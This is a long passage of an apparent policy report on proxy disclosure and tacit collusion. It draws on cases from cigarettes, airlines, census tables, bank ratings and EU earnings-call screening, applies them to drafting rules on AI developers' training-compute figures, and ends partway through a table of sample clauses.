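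Many countries adopted or strengthened such laws at different times. Bourveau and colleagues scored each American industry by how much it traded with those countries. For example, if 30% of an industry's trade was with Canada and 10% with Japan, a Canadian law would raise its score three times as much as a Japanese one. They could then compare companies in heavily exposed industries with companies in other industries over the same years. They also checked that the laws affected collusion. Known cartels involving American companies were more likely to break up afterwards, and profit margins and prices in the affected industries fell.

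As price-fixing became riskier, companies were less likely to black out the terms of their contracts with customers. After Canada's change, three American drug companies stopped redacting sales contracts, and after Japan's, two makers of storage devices did the same. Companies also became more willing to name their major customers and talked more about their products in conference calls with analysts. Bourveau and colleagues measured how much of the change in each company's behaviour over time a new law could explain, looking at the industry most exposed to each law:

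| What companies revealed | Share of the variation explained by each law |
|---|---|
| Terms of contracts with customers | 19% |
| Products, in calls with analysts | 3.97% |
| Names of major customers | 1.92% |

These percentages don't measure how many companies changed their behaviour, but the effect on contracts is much larger than the other two. That makes sense if companies were trying to coordinate, because competitors can learn the price, volume and quality of what a company sells from an unredacted contract.

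Companies might have published more for innocent reasons, such as raising money to compete harder or avoiding investor lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues argue against this because the companies did not become more open overall. They revealed no more about what they bought from suppliers, and they wrote less about their competitive position, information that would interest an antitrust authority but tell rivals little new. Companies that changed their disclosures also maintained their profits, while profits fell at the others. This comparison is less convincing because companies chose whether to change, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

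The study has no direct evidence of tacit collusion. Its argument depends on the assumption that when secret deals become riskier, some companies switch to public signals instead of competing. The pattern of the companies' disclosures supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

Here companies stopped hiding contract terms, which is nearly the reverse of the result for redacted contracts, where companies that hid terms tended to publish more news of other kinds. A company redacts a price when a rival could use it to undercut the company, but it may publish the same price if the rival would use it to avoid undercutting. AI developers that now keep their compute secret from one another might therefore disclose more if they wanted to coordinate.

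### "Capacity discipline"

Companies can signal to competitors without giving a figure. Several older US airlines told investors in their quarterly earnings calls that they would practise "capacity discipline", meaning they would avoid adding too many seats. With fewer seats for sale, airlines can charge more for each. According to Bourveau and colleagues, the Department of Justice began investigating in 2015 whether airlines had colluded over capacity, and asked for their communications with stock analysts.

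Economists tested the suspicion by searching transcripts of the calls for "capacity discipline" and related language, then comparing the results with the number of seats airlines offered on each route. When all the older airlines competing on a route had talked about capacity discipline, they offered about 1% to 2% fewer seats there.

The reduction in seats appeared only when the airlines were all talking about discipline at once, which is fairly good evidence that they were doing more than telling investors the truth. An airline that expects fewer passengers or higher fuel costs has its own reasons to cut seats and would naturally mention them in an earnings call, but its seats should then fall whether or not its competitors said the same thing. The evidence isn't conclusive, since something that affected all the airlines on a route could have prompted both the talk and the cuts.

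Theory also supports the idea that vague talk can help companies collude. Demand for flights changes unpredictably, so one airline can't easily tell whether another is cheating or just having a bad month. Economists have shown that companies can sustain collusion in these conditions even when nobody can verify their statements.

Authorities have limited power over such statements because securities law encourages companies to be open with investors. Bourveau and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court decided in 2007 that securities law takes priority where antitrust law is clearly incompatible with it. They also cite cases against Valassis and U-Haul in which the Federal Trade Commission presented evidence that companies had used conference calls to signal their willingness to raise prices. Authorities can therefore act against some statements to investors, but they would struggle to ban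 an entire subject. A ban on publishing compute figures wouldn't stop a listed AI developer from telling analysts that it intends to be disciplined about the size of its next training run.

### Agreeing to slow AI development

Some AI developers want to coordinate openly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that developers have time to make them safe. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or give them a narrow exemption from antitrust law. In July, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for some way of pacing development.

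Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement between developers to release models more slowly, because customers benefit when developers race to release better ones. The agreement would restrict that competition, much as an agreement between airlines to offer fewer seats does. Its purpose would be different, but the developers, like members of a cartel, would need a way to find out whether the others were keeping their word.

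Suppose three developers agree to keep every training run below 1e26 FLOP. If each could check the others' compute totals, none would have to fear that it was the only one complying. But the totals would also show each developer how far its rivals had got, which could speed up the race once the agreement ended. OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss would involve a similar exchange of information.

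Estimates from proxy figures would be too imprecise to enforce such a limit. If a developer used 1.2e26 FLOP and its rivals could estimate that total only to within a factor of 1.3, their estimates could range from 9.2e25 to 1.56e26, on either side of the limit. Rough estimates would still reveal a very large jump in compute. If regulators barred developers from publishing exact totals, developers might therefore know enough about each other's compute to race but too little to trust an agreement.

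The methods the CMA used for cement would only partly solve this. A total for three developers can show that somebody cheated but not who. If the developers reported a combined 4.5e26 FLOP for their largest runs, one that had used 1e26 would know that the other two had used 3.5e26 between them, so at least one of them had broken the limit. With a three-month delay, a developer could also finish a large training run before anyone saw the figures.

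An independent collector seems more useful. Amodei has committed Anthropic to what he calls embedded evaluators, outside experts who work in the company's offices with nearly the same access as its own risk staff. They could see a compute total immediately and tell other developers only whether it was below the limit. Rivals would still learn a ceiling, but much less than they would from the exact total. But Amodei also wants the evaluators to be free to publish their findings, and a scheme that kept exact totals from rivals would have to restrict that freedom.

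Rivals could infer little about what a developer will charge its customers from the compute used for one training run. They could infer more from its total computing capacity, which determines how many customers it can serve. Rivals that knew each other's capacity could use it as cement producers could use each other's volumes. An exemption meant only for safety would be easier to defend if it covered training runs and excluded capacity. Constantin does not say which figures, if any, Amodei would want developers to share.

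After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress let American airlines apply for a temporary exemption of this kind, so that they could agree to cut seats on flights within a state. Only Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines used it. *Collusive Duopoly* (2007) found that their explicit agreement reduced competition more than tacit collusion did. After the exemption expired, tacit collusion may have been enough to keep fares above the competitive level. If so, the two airlines had learned to coordinate without an agreement, and AI developers might do the same with what they learned about each other under a safety exemption.

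The higher fares in Hawaii also attracted a third airline, and a price war followed. A new company would find it much harder to enter frontier AI than to fly between islands. But existing developers outside an agreement, including those in other countries, could use the delay to catch up, so the members would need figures from them too.

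## Census tables and bank ratings: hiding numbers that reveal other numbers

The British cement order requires totals to cover at least three producers, and statistical offices need similar safeguards in almost every table they publish about businesses. They promise companies confidentiality but publish regional and industry totals from which a reader might work out a single company's figures. American bank supervisors face the same difficulty, because a bank's deposit insurance premium depends partly on a rating that the bank may not disclose.

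### Hiding a cell in a table

Suppose a statistical office prepares this table of annual sales, in millions of dollars:

| Region | Food | Machinery | Textiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 25 | 2 | 67 |
| Central | 30 | 60 | 20 | 110 |
| South | 50 | 45 | 1 | 96 |
| Total | 120 | 130 | 23 | 273 |

One company sells most of the machinery in the North, so the office wants to hide the 25. If it hides only that cell, a reader can recover the number by subtracting the other two cells from the row total (67 − 40 − 2 = 25). The office therefore also has to hide numbers that are harmless in themselves, which is called complementary suppression.

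The office could start by also hiding North textiles, the smallest number in the row. The row then shows only that machinery and textiles add up to 27, but a reader can still work out North machinery from its column, since 130 − 60 − 45 = 25. If the office hides South machinery too, the reader can find North textiles from its own column (23 − 20 − 1 = 2) and subtract it from 27. The exact figure is hidden only when the office hides South textiles as well.

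Even then, the reader can come very close. Textiles in the North and South must add up to 3, so North textiles are between 0 and 3, which puts North machinery between 24 and 27. Any guess in that range has a recovery error of at most 1.08.

The office could instead hide North food, Central food and Central machinery. North food and North machinery add up to 65, and nothing else in the table narrows the split, so North machinery could be anything from 0 to 65. This protects the company far better, but the three extra cells contain $130 million of sales that the office had no other reason to hide, compared with $48 million under the first choice. *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes the goal as making the risky cells ambiguous enough while suppressing as little information as possible.

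Real tables have too many cells to do this by hand. The US Department of Agriculture uses network-flow methods to choose the complementary cells for its agricultural census. These methods trace how a change in one hidden cell forces changes in others to keep every total the same. In the second version of the example, adding 1 to North machinery means taking 1 from North food, adding 1 to Central food and taking 1 from Central machinery. A computer can repeat this until some cell reaches zero, which gives one end of the range.

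An office can also reveal a hidden number by publishing two versions of a table. Suppose the preliminary version follows the first choice above and the final version follows the second. The preliminary version would show North food and the final version would show North textiles, so a reader could subtract both from 67 to get the hidden number. Offices can prevent this by hiding the same cells in each release and checking the final tables for new disclosures.

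### The p-percent rule

Before choosing complementary cells, an office has to decide which cells are risky. A simple test is the number of companies in the cell. The Department of Agriculture hides sales and similar amounts for cells with fewer than three farms. But a cell with 50 companies can still reveal one company's sales if that company accounts for nearly all of the cell's total.

The p-percent rule covers this case by testing how well the second-largest company in a cell could estimate the largest company's figure. Suppose the 25 for North machinery consists of 20 from the largest company, 4 from the second and 1 from everyone else. The second company can subtract its own 4 from 25 and get 21, which is only 5% above the true figure because it includes the 1 that the smaller companies sold.

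If *x*₁ is the largest company's figure and *R* is the total for all companies except the two largest, a cell is risky when

*R* < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

With *p* set at 20, the office can publish the cell only if *R* is at least 4. *R* is 1, so the office hides the cell. In Central, suppose the 60 consists of 20 from the largest company, 15 from the second and 25 from smaller ones. The second company could conclude only that the largest sold at most 45, more than twice the true amount, so the office can publish the 60.

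The rule uses the second-largest company because it can subtract more than any other single competitor. An outsider with nothing to subtract could conclude only that the largest company sold at most 25. Companies that pool their figures can make a closer estimate. If a single company sold the remaining 1 in North machinery, it and the second-largest could together subtract 5 and find that the largest sold exactly 20.

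An office can also use the rule to check its complementary cells. Under the first choice above, the second company would know that the North machinery total was at most 27, so the largest company sold at most 23. That choice fails because 23 is only 15% above the true figure, and the rule requires a gap of at least 20%. The second choice passes easily, since the largest company could have sold as much as 61.

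### Adding noise

Offices can avoid some of these losses by publishing every cell slightly altered. For sales, an office could multiply each company's figure by a random factor near 1. If it multiplied the three North machinery figures by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, it would publish 22 + 3.6 + 1.1 = 26.7. The second company would subtract its true 4 and estimate the largest company's sales at 22.7, which is 13.5% too high, compared with 5% using the unaltered total. In a cell with hundreds of similar companies, the random changes would mostly cancel out, so the published total would stay close to the true one.

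Britain's statistics office, the ONS, has altered census figures in two ways. One combines rounding with a minimum size. The other, cell key perturbation, changes counts by small random amounts and gives the same group of people the same change wherever the group appears. If the change were randomly chosen each time, a reader could collect many versions of one count and average out the changes. The ONS acknowledges that such methods make the data less useful and that it has to weigh this against the risk of disclosure.

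For the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau altered individual records before making any tables, as the CBS glossary describes. Tables made from one altered file still add up and agree with each other. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a method called differential privacy after its staff reconstructed many individual records from the 2010 tables. Each total in a table is an equation, and with enough tables a computer can solve the equations for people's ages, sexes and races.

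Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the office publishes. In its basic form, for any possible published result,

probability with the person's record ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two swapped. When ε is 0.1, including someone can make a result at most about 11% more likely, and when ε is 1, at most 2.7 times more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

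Demographers objected that the noise would make figures for small places and small groups unreliable. An error of five people hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but it is a tenth of a village of 50. Some critics argued that the Bureau had exaggerated the danger, because many of its reconstructed records could have been right by chance and an outsider couldn't tell which ones were right. Alabama sued over the method's effect on drawing electoral districts. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact, which protects the number used to divide seats in Congress but not the figures for small places.

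### Bank ratings and insurance premiums

American bank examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, named for the initials of its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the overall "composite" are rated from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), according to the Federal Register (2006). The composite rating affects how closely supervisors watch a bank, what the bank may do and how much capital it needs. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* explains that a bank rated 4 or 5 goes on a confidential "Problem List".

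One reason for keeping bank ratings secret is the fear that a published downgrade would make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Another is that publication might make supervision less effective. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* disputes both. It points out that people raised the second objection in the 1990s against telling banks their own ratings, and that later research found supervision had not become less effective.

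In 2005 the four federal agencies that then supervised banks and savings associations learned that some insurers were requesting or requiring CAMELS ratings from banks that wanted cover for lawsuits against their directors and officers. The agencies replied in their *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005) that the law prohibited such disclosure. They suggested that banks refer insurers to public financial reports and private ratings, and asked state insurance commissioners to help stop the requests. The supervisors were thus recommending proxies for the barred figure, and could accept insurers having a rough estimate of a bank's health as long as the examiners' own judgement stayed secret.

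The insurance premium is a much better proxy. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, multiplies an assessment base by a rate. Under rules from 2006, the rate depended on a risk category, which came from the bank's capital and its supervisory group:

| Bank's capital | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | I | II | III |
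| Adequately capitalized | II | II | III |
| Undercapitalized | III | III | IV |

The FDIC explained that the groups generally followed the composite CAMELS rating. Group A usually meant a rating of 1 or 2, group B a 3, and group C a 4 or 5.

Since 2011 the assessment base has been a bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity (roughly, the owners' money without items such as goodwill). Suppose a bank's public reports give $2.2 billion and $0.2 billion for these, so its base is $2 billion. A reader who also learned that the bank paid an assessment of $1.15 million for a quarter, or $4.6 million a year, could calculate its rate as 0.23%. Suppose that is the rate for category III. If the public reports show that the bank is well capitalized, it can only be in group C under the table, and the reader has identified a bank that is probably on the Problem List. The calculation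 doesn't always identify a single group, because an adequately capitalized bank in category II could belong to group A or B.

A later FDIC rule dropped the risk categories for established small banks and based their rates on financial ratios, with minimum or maximum rates that depend on the composite rating. A sample form, FDIC's *Assessment Rate Calculation*, also includes a weighted average of the six component ratings. Suppose the parts of the formula that a reader can calculate from public data total 4 cents per $100, and each point of the average rating adds 1.1 cents. A rate of 6.2 cents would imply an average rating of 2. If the bank paid the minimum rate, the reader would learn only that its average was at or below some value.

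### What the agencies withheld

Banks file detailed financial statements with their supervisors every quarter, and the agencies publish most of the contents. FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report)* (2011) gives the exceptions as they stood that December:

| Item | Which banks | Published for each bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the assessment base | All | Yes |
| Deposit insurance premiums (Schedule RI-E, item 2.g) | All | No |
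| Prepaid deposit insurance premiums (Schedule RC-F, item 6.f) | All | No |
| Troubled assets, called "criticized and classified items" | Large and highly complex | No |
| Nontraditional mortgages, subprime consumer loans and leveraged loans, as defined for premiums | Large and highly complex | No |
| Largest counterparty exposure and top 20 exposures | Highly complex | No |

The FDIC's statement doesn't give a reason for any of these exceptions, but the arithmetic suggests one for the two premium items. Because the assessment base is public, a reader who knew the premium could calculate the rate. The prepaid premiums look like complementary suppression. If a bank's prepaid premiums fell from $12 million to $10.85 million over a quarter, and it had added nothing, a reader could work out that it had used $1.15 million.

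The items for large banks are harder to explain this way. They feed into a scorecard that combines CAMELS ratings with financial measures to set premiums for about 110 institutions, according to the Federal Register's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2011). Withholding them would make it harder to work back to a rating if a premium leaked. But the items are also sensitive in themselves, since they reveal a bank's weak loans and how much it stands to lose if a particular counterparty fails. The Clearing House, an association of large banks, had recommended on broader grounds that any examination and supervision information in the reports stay confidential (*TCH Addresses Proposed Revisions to Call Reports*, 2011).

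### How well outsiders can estimate a rating

Outsiders can build their own versions of the rating even when premiums are withheld. American Banker reported that the SEC, which lacks the official ratings, used a private firm's model. Financial Planning's reprint of the article, *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think*, reports that most people think an exact copy is impossible, partly because examiners judge the quality of a bank's management. Some modellers leave management out and call the result "CAELS".

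Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had access to the confidential ratings of bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2005 to 2023. Their model explained 70% to 80% of the variation in the ratings, which doesn't mean it would guess 70% to 80% of them correctly. An outsider would do worse, because the model also uses each company's earlier confidential ratings. These may account for much of its success if ratings seldom change from one examination to the next. The ratings differed more from the model's predictions when examiners had more access to private information, which the secrecy protects.

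In May 2026, US regulators proposed an overhaul of the CAMELS bank ratings (Bloomberg Tax, *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process*, 2026). If the new ratings depend more on measurable finances and less on examiners' judgement, outsiders should be able to estimate them more accurately, even if the agencies disclose no more than they do now.

### Control over the numbers

A statistical office holds every cell of a table before it publishes any, so it can calculate what a reader could recover and change what it publishes. The FDIC knows how premiums depend on ratings because it wrote the formula. Bank regulators also design the reports banks file and decide which items to release. They can therefore remove one number and leave thousands of others public, instead of guessing which combinations might reveal a rating.

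Agencies can't control the figures that companies publish themselves. The Department of Agriculture doesn't let farms waive confidentiality in its agricultural census, but a statistical office can't stop a machinery company from publishing its sales in an annual report. If the second-largest company in the North did so, anyone else could subtract its sales of 4 from any published total. A bank that disclosed its deposit insurance costs in a shareholder report would likewise supply the number missing from the FDIC's public data.

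Most published figures about AI models come from their developers. To work out what those figures reveal about training compute, a regulator would need inputs, such as utilisation, that often only the developer knows.

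## When substitution happened and how regulators can detect it

To establish that a company substituted one figure for another, a regulator has to know what the company would have published without the rule, and in most of the cases so far nobody does. The table lists the closest thing to a substitute in each case, whether or not the companies meant it as one. It includes no AI developers because no known law bars them from publishing their compute or capability figures.

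| What companies had to withhold, or chose to | Reader who mattered | Substitute, or nearest thing to one | Information it kept | How outsiders noticed | Response and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" and similar words on cigarettes | Smokers | Names of colours | Nearly all | Researchers compared names, filters and sales | The FDA called renamed cigarettes new products and lost in court; sales hardly changed |
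| Probable and possible oil reserves, in filings | Investors | The same estimates on websites | All, but without official definitions | Companies told the SEC | The SEC allowed the figures in filings from 2010 |
| Adjusted profit, unless it met SEC conditions | Investors | Ordinary costs relabelled as unusual ones (suspected) | The profit figure itself | Researchers compared excluded costs with later income | Staff letters changed the layout but not the amounts excluded |
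| Full income statements on a company's own basis | Investors | Adjusted totals with a reconciliation | Totals, without every line | Researchers compared analysts' forecasts | Forecasts became less accurate |
| Contract terms (by choice) | Competitors | More forecasts and news | Totals, seldom the terms | Researchers counted disclosures | Investors remained less certain |
| Some dates and codes on airline fares | Rival airlines | Talk of "capacity discipline" (possibly) | Intentions, without fares | Economists searched earnings calls | Fares fell after the original case; a new investigation began in 2015 |
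| Freely chosen digits in spectrum bids | Rival bidders | Retaliatory bids without a code | The threat, less clearly | Economists studied the bids | The FCC hid bidders' identities; collusion seems to have become harder |
| Cement volumes | Rival producers | A membership fee, sent by mistake | Nearly all | The CMA learned of the payment | The CMA declared a breach but took no formal action |
| Bank ratings | Insurers and depositors | Public reports and private ratings | A rough idea of a bank's health | Supervisors learned that insurers wanted the ratings | Supervisors recommended these proxies and withheld premiums |
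| Benchmark speed of Chinese supercomputers (reportedly) | American officials | Hardware figures in scientific papers | Peak speed, and roughly the benchmark speed | Outsiders read the papers | China returned to the TOP500 in 2026 with another machine |

Cigarette colour names are the only clear case of substitution. Manufacturers hardly used them until the law banned the old words, and then they taught customers what each colour meant. The oil companies published the restricted estimates rather than substitutes. The supercomputer researchers and the companies that redacted contracts might have published the same information even without the restrictions.

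### What made substitution more likely

The cases suggest that substitution is more likely when the company gains from readers knowing the restricted figure, a proxy is easy to produce, readers can interpret the proxy, and the rule covers only one figure or one disclosure channel.

Whether a company substitutes another figure depends largely on what it gains from doing so. Cigarette makers wanted smokers to find the old Lights, and oil companies wanted investors to hear about their less certain reserves. AI21 Labs, by contrast, chose to stop disclosing its training compute and dropped its electricity and carbon figures as well. Companies under the same rule can also have different interests. A bank would gain from insurers knowing its rating only if the rating were good. AI developers with the largest training runs would probably gain the most from telling investors about them, so a regulator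 might look at those developers first.

Proxies cost little to produce in most of the cases. A company can add a page to a website for almost nothing, and an AI developer that already records its chip-hours can add a line to its release notes. Full adjusted income statements were an exception, because companies that dropped them had no equally good replacement.

Cigarette makers had to teach smokers what the colours meant, but bidders in spectrum auctions had rivals who were already looking for signals. Rival AI developers would need no help converting chip-hours into FLOP. Investors might need help, but one analyst or journalist could do the calculation for all of them.

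A rule's wording alone didn't determine whether substitution happened. A rule that covered only filings left oil companies free to use their websites, but the broad wording of the tobacco laws didn't stop cigarette makers from using substitutes. The CMA applied the British cement order to a membership fee, although the order names only volumes. A broad rule does little if the regulator won't say what it covers or can't enforce it.

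Some cases don't fit the conditions. Companies that redact contracts to keep the terms from competitors tend to publish more news of other kinds, because they gain from informing investors. The regulator therefore has to consider each group of readers separately. The Chinese supercomputer papers don't fit neatly either. If officials withheld the benchmark results to avoid American attention, they gained nothing from the papers, but the researchers gained recognition. Researchers at an AI company might likewise want to publish details that its managers would prefer to hide.

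The airlines are the hardest case to explain. After the 1994 settlement they still had reason to signal, communicating took little effort, their rivals were experts, and the settlement covered only certain uses of one database. All four conditions seem to have held, but fares fell. The airlines may have had no proxy as good as a fare with a future start date, or they may have feared another lawsuit.

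Ten cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they aren't a random sample. Researchers are more likely to study a ban that failed, because substitutes such as new cigarette packs attract attention, while a company that publishes nothing in the banned figure's place leaves little to study. The table therefore probably exaggerates how often bans lead to substitution. But it also omits any substitutes that outsiders never recognised, which would be most common where the intended readers were a few competitors.

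### Recovery: can readers work out the figure?

A regulator can ask analysts to estimate the barred figure from public information about a model, then compare their estimates with the true value, which the developer would have to report in confidence. The analysts should estimate the figure once without the suspected proxy and once with it, so that the drop in error shows how much the proxy adds. For Llama 3.1 405B, adding the chip-hours, chip type and number format to the parameter count would have cut the largest error from a factor of 8.7 to a factor of 1.3.

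The regulator should decide in advance what error is small enough to matter, which depends on the readers it has in mind.

The test also depends on the developer reporting the true value. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses checking a compute total calculated from the hardware against one calculated from the model's parameters. This is a weak check if the developer supplies the inputs for both. The paper also suggests that compute providers could verify usage without seeing a developer's proprietary information, which would give the regulator a separate source.

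Analysts' estimates may be less accurate than those of the readers the regulator is worried about. A rival, for example, knows what utilisation its own chips achieve, so its estimate could be much better. An accurate estimate can also be luck, since someone who guesses 1e26 FLOP for every large model will sometimes be right. The regulator therefore needs to check estimates for several models and compare their accuracy with that of a simple guess.

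The results can also go out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* says that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. If a regulator barred disclosure of a capability score and tested whether compute predicted it, a result from older models might not hold for new ones.

An accurate proxy is still not proof of substitution, because the developer may have published it before the ban too.

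### Timing: did use of the proxy rise after the ban?

To look for a change, a regulator can compare developers that the ban covers with developers that it doesn't. In this invented example, a rule bars only large developers from publishing training compute, and the regulator counts how many models' release notes give chip-hours:

| Invented figures | Year before the ban | Year after the ban | Change |
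|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers (covered) | 5 of 50 models (10%) | 30 of 50 models (60%) | +50 percentage points |
| Small developers (not covered) | 6 of 40 models (15%) | 10 of 40 models (25%) | +10 percentage points |

The small developers' increase is an estimate of what would have happened at the large ones without the ban. Subtracting it from the large developers' increase leaves 40 percentage points, or 20 of the 50 models, that the ban may explain. If the models were independent, the margin of error would be about 24 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

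But models from one developer aren't independent. If five large developers each released ten models a year, one company could raise the share by 20 points by adding chip-hours to its standard release notes. The regulator would have a sample of five companies rather than 50 models, so it should be much less confident than the calculation suggests.

Some large developers might also expect the ban and start publishing chip-hours before it takes effect. If this raised the large developers' first-year count from 5 models to 15, their increase would shrink to 30 points and the estimated effect would halve to 20 points, even though they were substituting just as much. Small developers could also hide the effect if they copied the large developers' release notes.

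It is just as possible to detect substitution that did not happen. If an energy law in the same year required large data centres to report electricity use, large developers would publish more proxies even without the ban. The two groups should therefore have shown parallel trends in publishing proxies for several years before the ban.

A regulator would need dated copies of model cards, papers and release notes from before the ban, because companies can edit their web pages. It should also choose which proxies to count before looking at the results. If it tested 20 unrelated proxies and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. But a list fixed in advance would miss any proxy that a developer invented later.

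When a ban covers every developer in a country, the regulator has no obvious comparison group. It could use foreign developers, but they may face different laws and investors. A very large and sudden change can still be convincing evidence of substitution, as it was when colours appeared in cigarette names.

### Reaction: do readers use the proxy?

A regulator can also check whether readers treat the proxy as they treated the barred figure. For a listed developer, the regulator could compare share price movements after past announcements of training compute with those after announcements of chip-hours. The cigarette researchers used sales to measure the response.

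Rivals' reactions are harder to see. *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2018) looked for them by examining how many seats airlines offered when they talked about "capacity discipline". An AI regulator could similarly check whether rivals changed their release dates or chip orders after a proxy appeared. It would also need legal access to rivals' internal documents, because a rival could use a proxy for months before doing anything visible.

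The lack of past data is a serious problem for AI because most leading developers already keep their training compute secret. Regulators may therefore have few announcements they can use to study how readers reacted to the figure itself. Release notes also contain prices and benchmark results, so if a developer's shares rise after it publishes the notes, the reported chip-hours may have had no effect.

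Readers can react strongly to a bad proxy. Smokers acted on the word "light" even though it was a poor guide to how much tar they would inhale. If investors acted on an inaccurate compute proxy, the ban would have left them worse informed without keeping them from acting. The absence of a reaction isn't conclusive either, since investors might have worked out the figure earlier from other sources.

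### How the European Commission found the tyre makers

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has tried detecting public signals automatically. In January 2024 it raided Michelin and several other tyre companies on suspicion of coordinating the prices of new replacement tyres. It hadn't received a complaint or a tip, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but had found the companies by searching transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts.

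The Commission obtained the transcripts from a financial data provider. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the Commission has screened more than 350,000 of them, from almost 15,000 companies worldwide between 2004 and 2022. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search, which looked for expressions commonly associated with collusion in more than 300,000 transcripts from the same years.

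The Commission began with two lists of two-word phrases. One had nearly 100 phrases about strategic business decisions, such as "price discipline", and the other had more than 400 about what competitors were doing or would do, such as "industry following". Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* gives these examples and reports that about half of the calls contained none of the phrases, so a single phrase was far too common to be suspicious. The tyre makers Michelin, Bridgestone, Continental, Goodyear, Pirelli and Nokian stood out because they used the phrases so often. Goodwin reports that their calls ranked among the top five or ten in the whole collection.

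Staff then read the tyre makers' calls, including calls that the software had not flagged, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. This made them less likely to miss a signal that an executive had worded differently. They found remarks about how competitors should set prices, leading or following on price, and how a company would respond to its rivals. Some phrases, such as "we want to send a signal", were striking. Others, such as "we are able to", could appear in almost any earnings call and are suspicious only in context.

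The Commission argued that no law required these statements and that its reviews of other sectors showed they weren't standard. In June 2024 it also raided a consultancy that it suspected of helping or encouraging the manufacturers to coordinate, according to *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation* (European Commission, 2024). *EU's tire cartel probe centers on earnings calls disclosures, enforcer says* (Hirst, 2025) reported that the case concerned both the companies' comments and their reactions to each other's disclosures. The phrase search could find the comments, but investigators had to establish the reactions separately.

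Michelin challenged the decision to raid it, and the EU's General Court ruled on July 9, 2025. To order the raid, the Commission needed "sufficiently serious indicia" of an offence, which is much less than proof. The Court accepted that executives could plausibly have meant their statements as signals. Michelin argued that such statements were normal and all came from question-and-answer sessions in which it had a duty to respond to analysts. The Court said the Commission could still check its suspicions, and that financial disclosure duties do not exempt a company from competition law.

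The Court annulled the decision for an earlier period, before January 16, 2019 (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case*, 2025). The Commission had searched calls from those years by the same method and found no suspicious statements, so it relied on later calls in which executives recalled how they had dealt with rising material costs. The Court held that these recollections didn't signal future prices and weren't enough to justify a raid. The Commission therefore can't use evidence it seized about that period (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*).

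The Court did not decide whether the tyre makers had colluded, and the investigation was still open in October 2025. The case shows that a search of public statements can justify further investigation, but it has not yet shown that such a search can find real collusion. Alston & Bird report that the competition department saw no systemic problem across the companies it screened.

Language models can narrow the search. *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications* (Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu, 2026) used one to screen almost 500,000 transcripts. It flagged about 600 (0.12%), few enough for people to check. The model was reasonably good at finding episodes that researchers already knew about, but this doesn't show how many unknown episodes it missed.

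An AI regulator could adapt this method by searching for chip names, chip-hours, electricity use and phrases such as "three times the compute". This search would be easier in one way, because a number with a unit is less ambiguous than a phrase like "price discipline". But many developers hold no earnings calls, so the regulator would have to collect model cards, papers, interviews and staff posts. It could then run a recovery test on the figures and phrases it found.

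The power to inspect a company would also help. Whether a proxy counts as a substitute depends on why the developer published it, and drafts of the release notes might show that staff added chip-hours after lawyers removed the FLOP total. A regulator that could read only public documents would have to infer the motive from timing. The General Court accepted that the tyre makers might destroy internal drafts if the Commission warned them of an inspection.

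### Leaks and outside estimates

Readers can also learn a barred figure without the developer's help. An employee may leak it, a supplier may announce how many chips it delivered, or researchers may estimate it from the size of a data centre. None of this is substitution, and a rule that binds only developers can't stop it. Cement producers could use each other's emissions data in this way.

A regulator can check whether the information came from the developer or from outsiders by repeating the recovery test without the developer's own statements. For example, the outside forecast for the 2025 Claude models may have been at least five times too high. If Anthropic had published chip-hours that cut the error to a factor of 1.3, most of the useful information would have come from Anthropic. If outsiders could already estimate the figure to within a factor of 1.3, a ban would hide little even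 if every developer obeyed it.

Some disclosures are harder to classify. A post by an anonymous employee may be a leak, or a manager may have approved it. A developer can also turn an outside estimate into a disclosure by confirming it. Suppose outsiders' estimates for a model range from 2e25 to 2e26 FLOP, and the developer tells a journalist that the 1e26 estimate is "about right". Readers then know the figure fairly closely, even though the developer hasn't published one.

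## How a rule on AI figures could be drafted to limit substitution

A regulator can make substitution harder by restricting more proxies, but most of those proxies have other uses. The table gives seven ways to word a rule on training compute. The sample clauses are invented for comparison, and no AI regulator appears to have proposed them. The last column names the closest rule a government has adopted, usually for another industry.

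| Approach | Sample clause | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name the figure | A developer may not publish a covered model's training compute. | The SEC's old limit on oil reserves in filings |
| List the proxies too | Nor may it publish the parameter count, token count or chip-hours. | The FDIC's withholding of premiums as well as ratings |
| Limit recovery | A developer may not publish figures from which a reader could work out the training compute to within a factor of three. | The p-percent rule for statistical tables |
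| Test the purpose | A developer may not publish anything in order to convey the training compute. | Vermont's ban on using prescription records for marketing (the Supreme Court struck it down) |
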